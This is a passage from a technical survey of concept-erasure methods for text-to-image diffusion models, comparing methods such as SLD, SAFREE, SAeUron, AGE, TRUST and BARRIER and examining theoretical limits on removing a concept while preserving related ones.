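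SLD can also wait a few steps before it intervenes, so that the layout is already set and only details change. Its four settings, from weakest to strongest, wait 15, 10, 7 and 0 steps. When Schramowski and colleagues applied it to nudity, the medium setting produced something like a bikini and the stronger ones something more like a dress. The weakest setting could suppress pornography while leaving nudes in oil paintings unchanged.

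SLD was tested on 4,703 prompts collected from real users that were likely to produce various kinds of inappropriate pictures. Classifiers flagged 39% of the original model's pictures and 9% of those made with SLD at its highest strength, which is roughly the classifiers' false-alarm rate. FID on ordinary captions worsened from 14.4 to 18.8, although people usually rated the new pictures at least as highly as the original model's. Neither FID nor these ratings measured the effect on related concepts specifically.

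Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) requires the user to list only the target concepts. The default text $S$ has twenty terms, including hate, violence, nudity and drug use. The user doesn't have to list related concepts, but only the weight $\mu$ protects them, so SLD also pushes back against any prompt that moves the image in the same direction as the target. SLD depends on what the model knows about the target, because otherwise the prediction for $S$ would contain nothing useful to subtract. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all images of the target from the training data.

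In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) argue that steering along a single direction is too coarse for a category like sexual content, because it leaves the target in the picture when weak and distorts harmless parts when strong. Their method divides the category into sub-concepts and pairs each with a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". It starts steering when the prompt's direction becomes similar enough to the target's, and then changes only the regions that match a sub-concept. The user has to supply the sub-concepts, with example phrases and pictures, and any sub-concept left out has no safe counterpart of its own. Kil and colleagues also found that standard detectors often classify meaningless noise as safe, so a method can get a good safety score by ruining the picture.

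### SAFREE

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, change the prompt's embeddings before they reach the denoising network. The user lists several phrases that describe the target. Their embeddings form the columns of a matrix $C$ and together span a subspace. The matrix

$$P_C = C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

extracts the part of any vector that lies in this subspace, and $I - P_C$ keeps the rest.

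SAFREE then looks for the words that bring the prompt close to the target. It leaves out one word at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far this average is from the subspace. It flags a word if leaving it out gives a distance more than 1% above the mean for the other words. SAFREE replaces the flagged word's embedding $e$ with $P_I(I-P_C)\,e$, where $P_I$ projects onto the space spanned by these averages. Applying $P_I$ keeps the new embedding close to the kind of input the model normally receives. Replacing flagged words with empty ones made pictures worse.

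Neighbours can lose part of their meaning. In the earlier example, "donkey" had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "horse". If "horse" were the only listed phrase and SAFREE flagged "donkey", removing the horse direction would leave the donkey embedding with 60% of its length. SAFREE flags a word based on how it compares with the other words in the same prompt, so this can happen even in a harmless prompt.

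To limit such damage, SAFREE uses the changed prompt for only some steps. With the published settings, its formula gives 5 steps if the projection leaves the prompt's direction unchanged and 7 if the projection rotates that direction by 90 degrees. During these steps, SAFREE also weakens some of the image's coarse features.

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on artists' styles, using GPT-4o to identify them. When they used it to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o still recognized him in 35% of the pictures requested in his style, down from 95%. Recognition of the other artists fell from 95% to 85%. UCE kept the others at 98% but hardly removed Van Gogh, who stayed at 95%. Although most of the other artists' styles remained recognizable with SAFREE, it changed their pictures much more than UCE did, with a perceptual distance from the originals of 0.31 compared with 0.05.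 Unlike many weight edits, SAFREE also worked on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 without modification.

### Sparse autoencoders and SAeUron

Other methods intervene in the denoising network's activations. A single number in an activation often contributes to many concepts, so setting it to zero would affect all of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept.

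Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained such autoencoders on the output of cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5. An activation $x$, which has 1,280 numbers here, passes through an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

The matrices and the offset $b$ are learned. The list of features $z$ is usually longer than $x$, but TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimizes

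$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}} ,$$

so the few active features have to reproduce the activation as well as possible. The second term makes features that have long been inactive take part in the reconstruction, since otherwise many would never be used. Nothing in this loss mentions horses or any other concept.

SAeUron then finds the features for a target by calculating each feature's share of the total feature activity in pictures with the target and subtracting its share in pictures without the target. On average, fewer than two features per object score high enough to be selected. While the model generates a picture, SAeUron encodes the activation, multiplies any selected feature that is unusually active by a negative number, and decodes the result. The decoder adds up the features' contributions, so the contributions of the other features stay the same.

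When SAeUron removes horses, it spares donkeys only if the model represents the two animals with different features. The comparison pictures without horses therefore need to include important related concepts. If they contain no donkeys, a feature that responds to both animals will look specific to horses, and SAeUron may select it.

Cywiński and Deja used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, and took the results for other methods from its authors. For the removal of objects, a classifier gave these results:

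| Method | Target no longer recognized | Other objects recognized | Styles recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

SAeUron kept far more than ESD or UCE, but SalUn did better in every column. SAeUron was strongest at removing styles, where all three figures were above 96%. The benchmark's model had extra training on these same objects and styles, and the autoencoders were trained on pictures of them too. When Cywiński and Deja tried to remove concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, SAeUron removed some but was less accurate.

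Autoencoders also tend to spread one concept over several features. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) use labels during training to assign each concept to a single feature. They report a 9.22% improvement over SAeUron on the benchmark's objects, and less nudity in a separate test. But before training the autoencoder, developers have to label every concept they may want to remove. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes a variant that trains the autoencoder to give each concept a distinct pattern across all the features.

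### Why users can leave these steps out

SLD changes the sampling formula, SAFREE changes the prompt's embeddings, and SAeUron inserts an extra module, an autoencoder, but all three leave the model's weights unchanged. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the standard generation code without these additions. Cassano and colleagues note that detaching the autoencoder restores the original model exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deleting protective code among the ways people can remove safeguards from open-weight models. This had apparently happened by 2022, when Schramowski and colleagues found that the public website Lexica would generate pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker withholds.

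A company that runs the model itself can change the list of targets immediately, or use different lists for adults and children. But every picture requires extra computation. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, a picture took 9.85 seconds with SAFREE and 6.78 seconds with a model edited by UCE. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that on SDXL-Turbo, a faster model, SAFREE added 14% to the generation time and SAeUron 73%. Cywiński and Deja had measured only 10% for SAeUron in their own setup.

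### How far the damage spreads

The remaining methods change the weights. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how such an edit, and the anchor chosen for it, affects other concepts. They took 25 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and arranged them in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They then removed one concept at a time, generated 500 pictures of each of the 25, and checked whether a classifier had the right category among its top five guesses. If $G_0(j)$ is the original model's success rate for concept $j$ and $G_e(j)$ the rate after removing concept $e$, the damage is

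$$\Delta(e,j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j) .$$

With an empty prompt as the anchor, removing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, reduced its rate to zero. The rates for the other four dog breeds also fell considerably, while most other categories hardly changed. The other removals likewise mainly affected related categories. Removing one concept could harm a second more than removing the second harmed the first.

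The model got worse at drawing two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells), whichever concept was removed. Before any removal, it had drawn them recognizably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, with the bell cote and the projector as the fragile concepts. A concept can therefore be at risk because the model was already poor at drawing it, even if it has little to do with the one being removed.

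Bui and colleagues also removed nudity, guns, Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. These removals hardly affected the 25 categories, apart from the two fragile concepts. But none of the categories is a person or a kind of figure painting, so this result doesn't show that removing nudity leaves related concepts intact.

The next experiment compared seven anchors for one target in each group. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also removed the least of the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best anchors were close relatives of the target, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, or a moving van for a garbage truck. These preserved other concepts better than a broad category like "dog", the kind of anchor concept ablation usually uses.

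Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such an anchor during training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\, \max_{a} \Big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert^2\Big] .$$

The inner search favours an anchor $a$ whose original prediction differs from the current prediction for the target $c$, which rules out synonyms. It also favours anchors that the edit has already disturbed, which are likely to be concepts close to the target. Training then moves the target towards the chosen anchor and repairs the damage to that anchor. The anchor can be a mixture of a few words from a vocabulary.

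In another test, Bui and colleagues removed five of ten object classes at once and kept the other five. These are the averages over four such splits, again using the classifier's top five guesses:

| Method | Removed classes not recognized | Kept classes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| Concept ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% |
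| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

AGE preserved the kept classes almost completely. But the ten classes are as different as churches and golf balls, so the test mostly measures damage to concepts that have little in common with the removed ones. The older methods' poor results also suggest that damage is limited to closely related concepts only when a single concept is removed.

AGE needs the target concepts and a vocabulary to search. Its loss protects only the current anchor at any moment, so how well a related concept outside the vocabulary is preserved depends on how similar it is to the anchors the search finds. When the target was nudity, these anchors included "model", "drawing" and "toy", and Bui and colleagues measured preservation only by FID on ordinary captions.

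*CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) aims to remove a concept without a hand-picked anchor. It trains a small network to split the target's effect on the noise prediction into four components, then changes only the component that responds to the prompt's wording but stays stable across different starting noises. It protects only the empty prompt. In tests on the same ten dissimilar classes, a classifier still found the removed object in 9.4% of pictures and recognized other objects in 87.8%, compared with 90.5% for the original model. This is a modest improvement over ESD, which scored 15.2% and 83.8% with the same protection.

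### Selecting neurons with TRUST

SalUn selects which weights to train only once, at the start. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) found that the set of weights most important for a target changes after every update, so their method, TRUST, selects them again at each step. It generates a picture of the target and uses CLIP to score how well the picture matches the prompt. It then selects the cross-attention weights that most strongly affect this score when changed slightly, called concept neurons. Training changes only these weights, either to reduce their number or to make the noise prediction less sensitive to them.

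Mansi and colleagues identified surprisingly few of them, 23 for Van Gogh and 14 for "dog". Simply switching off the 23 removed Van Gogh's style but also damaged unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man, so those weights were also used for other concepts. Switching off the 14 didn't stop the model from drawing dogs, so much of its information about dogs was stored elsewhere.

For this reason TRUST needs a list of concepts to preserve, even though it trains so few weights. Mansi and colleagues used 80 everyday concepts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Without this list, removing "dog" also damaged "cat", but not mountains or rocks. To test the effect on unlisted concepts, they protected only 40 of the 80. The average CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.305 for the listed concepts and from 0.309 to 0.307 for the others. The protection apparently extends beyond the list,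 but serious damage to one closely related concept could have little effect on an average over 40 varied concepts.

Another test measured whether removing a style also affects the objects in prompts that mention it. On 300 prompts for objects in Van Gogh's style, removing the style reduced its score from 0.88 to 0.18, but also reduced the score for the objects from 0.93 to 0.82, mainly because of flowers, trees and other natural subjects. Mansi and colleagues suspect that the model associates these subjects with Van Gogh because he painted them so often.

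TRUST can also remove a combination of concepts while keeping each concept on its own. For example, it can remove "child drinking alcohol" but keep "child" and "alcohol". After it removed four such combinations, a score for how closely images matched other prompts fell only from 0.813 to 0.788. Removing combinations suits cases where the separate concepts are harmless and the combination is easy to name.

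### Limiting changes with BARRIER

A preservation list like UCE's holds the model's response steady at one point for each listed concept. In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) try to limit the change over whole regions of activations. They record a layer's activations for examples of the target and find the few directions in which these vary most. The ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile in these directions form a box for the target. Protected boxes lie next to it and extend to limits calculated from both the target examples and examples of what the model should keep.

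If training changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its offset by $\Delta b$, the output for an activation $x$ changes by

$$\Delta W x + \Delta b = (\Delta W m + \Delta b) + \Delta W_f\, z_f + \Delta W_r\, z_r .$$

Here $m$ is the target's average activation, $z_f$ is the position of $x$ along the target's main directions, and $z_r$ is its position along all others. BARRIER penalizes the first term, which shifts every concept equally, and the last term. For the middle term, it calculates the smallest and largest possible change in each protected box and adds their squares to the loss. Miksa and colleagues prove that no activation in the box can change by more than the square root of this sum.

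Along a single direction, for example, the target's box might run from −1 to 1 and a protected box from 1 to 3. If an update changes each output by 0.1 times its position, outputs in the protected box change by 0.1 to 0.3. The squares of those two values sum to 0.10, and the guaranteed limit is the square root, about 0.32. In the target's box, the change is at most 0.1. Because the layer is linear and the target lies closest to zero, protecting the surroundings also restricts the removal. Miksa and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, which the weight of the penalty controls.

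The guarantee also applies to the output of only one layer at a time, and its strength depends on how low training brings the loss. It doesn't ensure that the kept concepts fall in the protected boxes. If a donkey's activations fall inside the horse's box, nothing directly holds them in place there. With two directions, eight regions surround the target's box, and the protected boxes cover only two of them, at opposite corners. A second theorem covers all other activations, but its limit is looser farther from the target's average and in directions where the target and the kept examples have nearly the same range, which is likely for close neighbours.

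BARRIER requires examples of the target concept but no list of related concepts. Examples of what the model should keep only help to set the outer limits, and a fixed margin can replace them. On FLUX.1 [dev], BARRIER produced the fewest nudity detections among the methods that Miksa and colleagues compared. Its CLIP score matched the original model's, but that score can miss damage to a few related concepts.

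### Describing a concept with more than one word

In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single word describes a concept poorly. A word is one point in the embedding space, but a model can draw the same concept from many descriptions, and even from the word's embedding with noise added. A broad word also overlaps with related words, as "man" and "woman" do because both involve faces and bodies.

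Their remedy, Diversified Unlearning, puts the target and its anchor into the same varied contexts. If the target is Barack Obama and the anchor is "a man", training matches the prediction for Obama waving to the original prediction for a man waving, and does the same for many other situations:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(k + c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(k + a)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $k$ is a context, $c$ the target and $a$ the anchor. Because the context appears on both sides, the model has less reason to change how it draws waving. Pham and colleagues also say that prompts with a context are less closely related to neighbouring concepts than the bare word is.

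The same approach failed when they applied it directly to methods that edit cross-attention, because removing the embedding of a person waving also partly removed the concept of waving. They instead blended the contexts, such as waving, into the embedding of the target's name and added those contexts to the preservation list.

Pham and colleagues report better removal and preservation for celebrities, objects, cartoon characters, nudity and artistic styles. For celebrities, the removal score improved by roughly 50%. The user has to supply the target, an anchor and a set of contexts. Any explicit protection for other concepts comes from the underlying method. ESD has no preservation term, so with ESD, whether an unlisted related concept is preserved depends entirely on how well the contexts and anchor isolate the target. Obama, who differs from "a man" in a few features, is easier to isolate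 than "man" itself, because no choice of contexts can remove the face and body that "man" and "woman" have in common.

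## What theory says about removing one concept and keeping its neighbours

Every method described so far leaves some of the target behind or damages something else. Better engineering might solve this, or there might be a limit to how well any method can remove the target and preserve everything else. Researchers have proved several such limits, but each proof uses its own definition of removal, and some of these definitions are stricter than a developer would need to remove nudes and keep statues.

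### What can survive when no trace of the target remains

In information theory, the absence of internal traces means that the model's representation is statistically independent of the target. Let $A$ record whether a picture shows a nude, let $X$ record whether it shows a lot of bare skin, and let $Z$ be the representation after removal. The mutual information $I(Z;X)$ is the number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $X$. The conditional entropy $H(X\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, in bits, that remains once $A$ is known. If $Z$ is independent of $A$, then

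$$I(Z;X) \le I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X\mid A)$$

$$= I(Z;X\mid A) \le H(X\mid A) .$$

The first step holds because $Z$ can't carry less information about $X$ and $A$ together than about $X$ alone. The chain rule then splits the joint information into two parts, and the first is zero because $Z$ and $A$ are independent. The last step holds because, once $A$ is known, $Z$ can't carry more information about $X$ than the uncertainty that remains in $X$.

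Suppose that half of all pictures are nudes, and that 90% of the nudes but only 10% of the other pictures show a lot of skin. Half of all pictures then show a lot of skin, so the uncertainty about whether a given picture does is 1 bit. Knowing whether the picture is a nude reduces that uncertainty to $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.469 bits. A representation that carries no information about whether a picture is a nude can therefore keep at most 0.469 of the 1 bit about skin.

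In this example the true maximum is even lower, at 0.2 bits. The best representation marks some pictures "skin", some "no skin" and the rest "unknown". Each mark has to be equally common among nudes and other pictures, or it would reveal something about nudity. Only 10% of the other pictures show skin, so the mark "skin" can cover at most 10% of the nudes as well. The mark "no skin" has the same limit, because only 10% of the nudes show no skin. The other 80% of pictures have to stay "unknown", and half of them show skin. Reaching 0.2 bits also requires a removal step with access to both variables. A step with access only to skin can't keep any information about skin, because any mark that is more common with skin is also more common among nudes.

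*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves this bound for the case where $X$ is the entire original representation, such as the vector that a language model computes for a text. The theorem assumes that the removal step takes only $X$ as input, that all the variables have finitely many values, that each value of $X$ occurs with only one value of $A$, and that $X$ has more possible values than $A$. The last two assumptions fail in the skin example, because skin occurs both with and without nudity and both variables have two values. The inequality still holds there, because the derivation above uses only independence, but the paper's method for reaching the limit doesn't apply.

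The paper illustrates that method with four equally likely representations, two for each value of the concept. These could be, for example, a standing horse, a galloping horse, a standing donkey and a galloping donkey. Telling the four apart takes 2 bits, one for species and one for pose. The removal step gives both standing animals one new representation and both galloping animals another. This keeps the full bit about pose, which is exactly $H(X\mid A)$. But the new representations no longer distinguish horses from donkeys, so removing the horse also removes the donkey.

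The limit is reachable here because the two species have the same distribution of poses. If horses galloped more often than donkeys, a galloping pose would be evidence of a horse, and removal would have to blur the pose too. In tests on synthetic data, the paper's method reached the limit only when the groups had equal distributions.

A less strict goal allows some information about the target $A$ to remain. A representation that keeps $u$ bits about the neighbour $X$ must also keep at least $u - H(X\mid A)$ bits about $A$. Keeping the full bit about skin therefore leaves at least 0.531 bits about nudity.

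Most practical methods don't aim for independence. LEACE, a widely used method for removing concepts from embeddings, ensures only that no linear classifier can detect the target. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers may still recover it, so the bound doesn't apply. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried to block nonlinear classifiers too and tracked the loss of useful information during erasure. The loss was smaller for representations from more capable models, which separate concepts better.

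The bound also need not apply if the goal is only to keep the target out of the model's pictures, because the model can recognize the word "horse" internally and still draw a donkey. Proving a limit for this weaker goal requires a different argument.

### The overlap theorem

Wang and colleagues derive such a limit from the activations in the denoising network. For a prompt $p$, they take the output of one cross-attention layer at one step of generation and average it over the positions in the image to get a single vector, $\Phi(p)$. A concept's region is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose pictures show it. They then widen each region to include every point within a distance $\rho$ of it.

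The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_{\text{target}} \cap R_{\text{others}}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_{\text{target}}\big)} ,$$

where $R$ stands for the widened regions and $R_{\text{others}}$ combines those of all other concepts. If $\kappa = 0$, the target has its region to itself. If $\kappa = 1$, it shares all of it.

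Removal is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. This includes prompts that never name the target, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack. The preservation error $\gamma$ is a limit on how far the activations for other concepts move on average, with each concept counting equally. Writing $\Phi'$ for the activations after removal, it requires

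$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\lVert \Phi'(p) - \Phi(p) \rVert < \gamma ,$$

where $p$ is a random prompt for a concept other than the target. The theorem is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L} .$$

The constant $L$ comes from the first of two assumptions, which is that when an activation moves, the probability that the picture shows a given concept changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The second assumption is that robust removal moves every activation in the target's region by at least a minimum distance $\Delta$.

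The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before removal. Afterwards, the probability of a horse is at most $\varepsilon$, so it has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$. By the first assumption, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Wang and colleagues argue that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the region shared with horses, and that these activations also move at least this far. The rest move by zero or more, so the average movement for other concepts is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

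If $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\kappa$ is positive, $\gamma$ must also be positive, so no method that removed the concept perfectly would also preserve its neighbours perfectly.

To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as a horse and a stallion, or a horse in a field and a horse on a beach. The probability of the concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. If $L = 0.174$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, horse prompts must move by at least 5.5 units. They estimate the overlap of "horse" at 0.81, so by the theorem other concepts must move by at least 4.4 units on average. For "castle", with an overlap of 0.27, the minimum is 1.5 units.

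After TRUST removed "horse", horse prompts moved by 15.8 units on average, prompts for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and prompts for castles and cars by 3.1. The neighbours also moved further than the unrelated concepts with the other five methods tested, though by only 0.9 with SalUn.

### How the overlap is estimated

Nobody can calculate the volume of a region with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues use samples. For each concept, they run the same 50 prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing only the concept word. They record the activations in the middle of the denoising network at step 25 of 50.

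For each target, they consider ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated concepts, such as a cactus or a jellyfish. They keep the plausible neighbours whose average activation is close enough to the target's. They then estimate $\kappa$ as the share of the target's 50 activations that lie within a distance $\rho$ of at least one neighbour's activation, where $\rho$ is the median distance between two of the target's own activations. If the target is a horse, for example, a horse activation counts as overlapping when a neighbour's activation is at least as close to it as two horse activations typically are to each other.

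The table also includes their estimates at an earlier and a later step:

| Target | Neighbours found at step 25 | Step 10 | Step 25 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Bear | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Horse | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cat | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
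| Castle | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

All five neighbours of "dog" are themselves dogs. Robust removal of dogs has to work for every prompt, including "a labrador", so losing labradors is part of the task and shouldn't count as collateral damage. The estimate of 0.89 therefore doesn't measure how much dogs overlap with wolves or foxes.

"Horse" has the same problem to a lesser degree. Mares cover 78% of the horse activations and stallions 66%, and both are horses. Donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. Wang and colleagues don't report the combined figure for these three, but it must be between 41% and 81%. The neighbours of "castle" are mostly different kinds of building, and each covers only 5% to 12% of its activations. Some of the contrast between castles and animals may therefore come from the choice of neighbours.

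The estimate for "castle" falls from 0.77 at step 10 to 0.27 at step 25, while the estimates for the animals change little. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the early steps fix only layout and large shapes, which a castle, a palace and a cathedral share. The battlements and windows that distinguish them come later. A horse and a mare, by contrast, look alike even in their details.

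If this explanation is right, removing "castle" by editing the early denoising steps would also affect palaces, while editing the later steps could leave them mostly unchanged. MACE concentrates on the later steps for the same reason when it removes one of two similar-looking celebrities.

The estimated overlap also depends on the layer. Across the six layers that Wang and colleagues tested, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 for "castle" and from 0.36 to 0.78 for "cat". "Castle" came last at five layers and had slightly more overlap than "cat" at the other, so the broad ranking is fairly stable.

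In the larger model SDXL, the estimate for "castle" was 0.72. In FLUX, which has no comparable cross-attention layer, a substitute measure gave 0.99 for the overlap of "airplane" with "teapot", so that measure couldn't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones.

The same procedure works on text encoders. In a set of ten concepts, nine overlapped completely in SDXL's CLIP text encoder, but only three overlapped at all in its denoising network. The T5 encoder in FLUX had no measurable overlap for any of the five targets in the table. Even so, removing "dog", "cat" or "castle" from FLUX with ESD badly damaged their neighbours. CLIP may contribute to entanglement, as Kim and colleagues suspect, but entanglement can still occur when the text encoder separates concepts well.

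Wang and colleagues suggest using $\kappa$ to predict which concepts a developer can remove cleanly, before trying any removal method. They have estimated it only for objects and animals, not for nudity, artistic styles or particular people.

### Where the proof needs more than overlap

The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, but the proof requires a share of the prompts for other concepts. Wang and colleagues therefore assume in the appendix that at least a share $\kappa$ of the other concepts' prompts have activations in the overlap. They call this assumption "mass-volume regularity" and write that it holds if those activations are spread roughly evenly over their regions.

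But an even spread instead gives the overlap as a share of the other concepts' regions, and this share can be far smaller. Their experiments on the five main targets use a vocabulary of 65 concepts, seven of which are neighbours of "horse". Suppose every prompt for these seven fell in the horse region and no other prompt did, which roughly fits their finding that other concepts hardly overlap with the target. The share would then be 7 out of 64, or 11%, rather than 81%.

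The difference matters even more for nudity. Almost every picture of a nude is also a picture of a person, so if "person" is among the other concepts, $\kappa$ is close to 1 and the theorem predicts the greatest possible damage. But most prompts for a person produce someone clothed. If 2% produced a nude, the same argument would guarantee only 2% of that damage for "person".

One can repair this step by replacing $\kappa$ with $q$, the share of the other concepts' prompts whose activations fall in the target's region. The bound becomes $\gamma \ge q(1-\varepsilon)/L$. For a close neighbour alone, $q$ could be larger than $\kappa$. But the table's estimates are of $\kappa$, and Wang and colleagues don't report $q$.

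A second step is harder to repair. The proof shows that activations in the horse region have to move, then extends this minimum movement to the widened region "by continuity". A prompt that always produces a donkey and never a horse has a horse probability of 0, while a typical horse prompt has a probability of 1. By the theorem's first assumption, their activations must be at least $1/L$ apart. The donkey activation can therefore lie only in the added margin, and its distance from every horse activation is at least the minimum movement the proof requires. Continuity ensures that sufficiently close points move by similar amounts, but it allows the movement to fall to zero over that distance.

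A model with only two prompts shows how the theorem can fail. The activation for "horse" is at 0 on a line and the activation for "donkey" is at $1/L$. Extending each point by $1/L$ in both directions gives two regions, and half of the horse region overlaps with the donkey region, so $\kappa = 0.5$. An edit then moves "horse" to $1/L$ and leaves "donkey" where it is, so the model draws a donkey for both prompts. Removal is perfect and the donkey hasn't changed, although the theorem's two main assumptions and mass-volume regularity all hold. According to the theorem, "donkey" should have moved by at least $0.5/L$ on average.

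This edit is an ideal version of what anchor-based methods attempt. A real network usually can't change its output for one prompt alone, because the same weights also process neighbouring prompts, as in the earlier single-matrix example. Shared weights are therefore a good reason to expect damage to neighbours. But they limit particular kinds of edit, whereas the theorem is supposed to cover every method.

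The theorem is best read as conditional. If an edit moves everything near the target as far as the target has to move, neighbours that overlap with the target can't stay in place. The measurements support the assumption about how far neighbours move for existing methods. After TRUST removed "horse", the neighbours moved by more than the required 5.5 units, and with STEREO they moved even further than the horses did.

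### Whether moved activations mean worse pictures

Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that activations move. The assumption about $L$ limits how much a picture can change for a given movement but sets no minimum, so a large movement may do little damage. A donkey's activation could move a long way in a direction that affects only the lighting, or that has no visible effect.

Wang and colleagues' measurements for "dog" include such a case. ESD moved the neighbours' activations by 235 units on average, almost twice the 124 units for AdvUnlearn. These distances are much larger than those given earlier because they come from a different layer and include every image position. Yet a classifier recognized the neighbours 94% as often as in the original model after ESD, compared with 63% after AdvUnlearn. STEREO moved the activations only slightly further than ESD, by 257 units, but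 the classifier then recognized the neighbours only 2% as often as in the original model.

The constant $L$ also has to account for everything the measured layer misses. Stable Diffusion's denoising network has shortcuts that carry information directly from early layers to late ones, bypassing the middle layer where Wang and colleagues measure. A change that travels through a shortcut can alter the picture without changing the measured activation much. Wang and colleagues therefore describe $L$ as an effective constant for the whole network. The more the picture depends on other routes, the larger $L$ has to be and the weaker the theorem's guarantee.

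An output filter is the extreme case. It can block every picture of a horse without moving any activation, so no finite $L$ would cover it. Wang and colleagues limit the theorem to methods that move the target's activations, which excludes output filters.

The estimate of 0.174 also comes only from comparing different prompts in the original model. The proof compares the same prompt before and after an edit, and an edit can produce activations that no ordinary prompt produces.

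As further evidence that the formula is accurate, they calculated the value of $L$ for each target at which the bound would exactly equal the movement of the neighbours' activations. With STEREO, this value was nearly the same for all five targets, from 0.0032 to 0.0035, as it should be if $L$ is a constant and STEREO operates at the limit. With the other four methods they checked, the values varied by 24% to 57%.

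However, this calculation combines movements from one layer with estimates of $\kappa$ from another. At the layer where they measured the movements, their estimates of $\kappa$ are 0.39 for "castle", 0.36 for "cat", 0.61 for "horse", 0.91 for "bear" and 0.76 for "dog". With these estimates, the formula gives values of $L$ from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, a more than threefold range, so the values no longer agree closely.

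The general pattern holds up better than the formula. With all five methods, neighbours of the four animals moved further on average than neighbours of "castle". Averaged over the five targets, none of the thirteen methods that Wang and colleagues tested combined strong removal with good preservation.

### Unlearning with only the data to forget

A removal method is also limited by the information it receives. ESD receives a finished model and the name of a target, but no information about what the model should keep. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies a similar situation for individual training examples. Its "forget-only" procedure receives the trained model and the examples to delete, but not the remaining data, the training logs or earlier versions of the model.

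The procedure succeeds if its output is almost indistinguishable from a model retrained without the deleted examples. Training and deletion may involve chance, so the definition compares probability distributions over models. The guarantee must hold for every dataset and every deletion request up to a given size. Radić and colleagues also require that a request to delete nothing leaves the model nearly unchanged, because otherwise a procedure could succeed by always returning the same useless model.

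A forget-only procedure, which receives just the trained model and the deletion request, provably can't match retraining for many common learning algorithms. Take a learner that stores only the smallest number with a positive label. One dataset has positive labels at 3 and 4, and another at 3 and 9, so both produce the model "3". After the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives "4" for the first dataset and "9" for the second. The forget-only procedure can't give the right answer for both, because it receives the same model and the same request each time.

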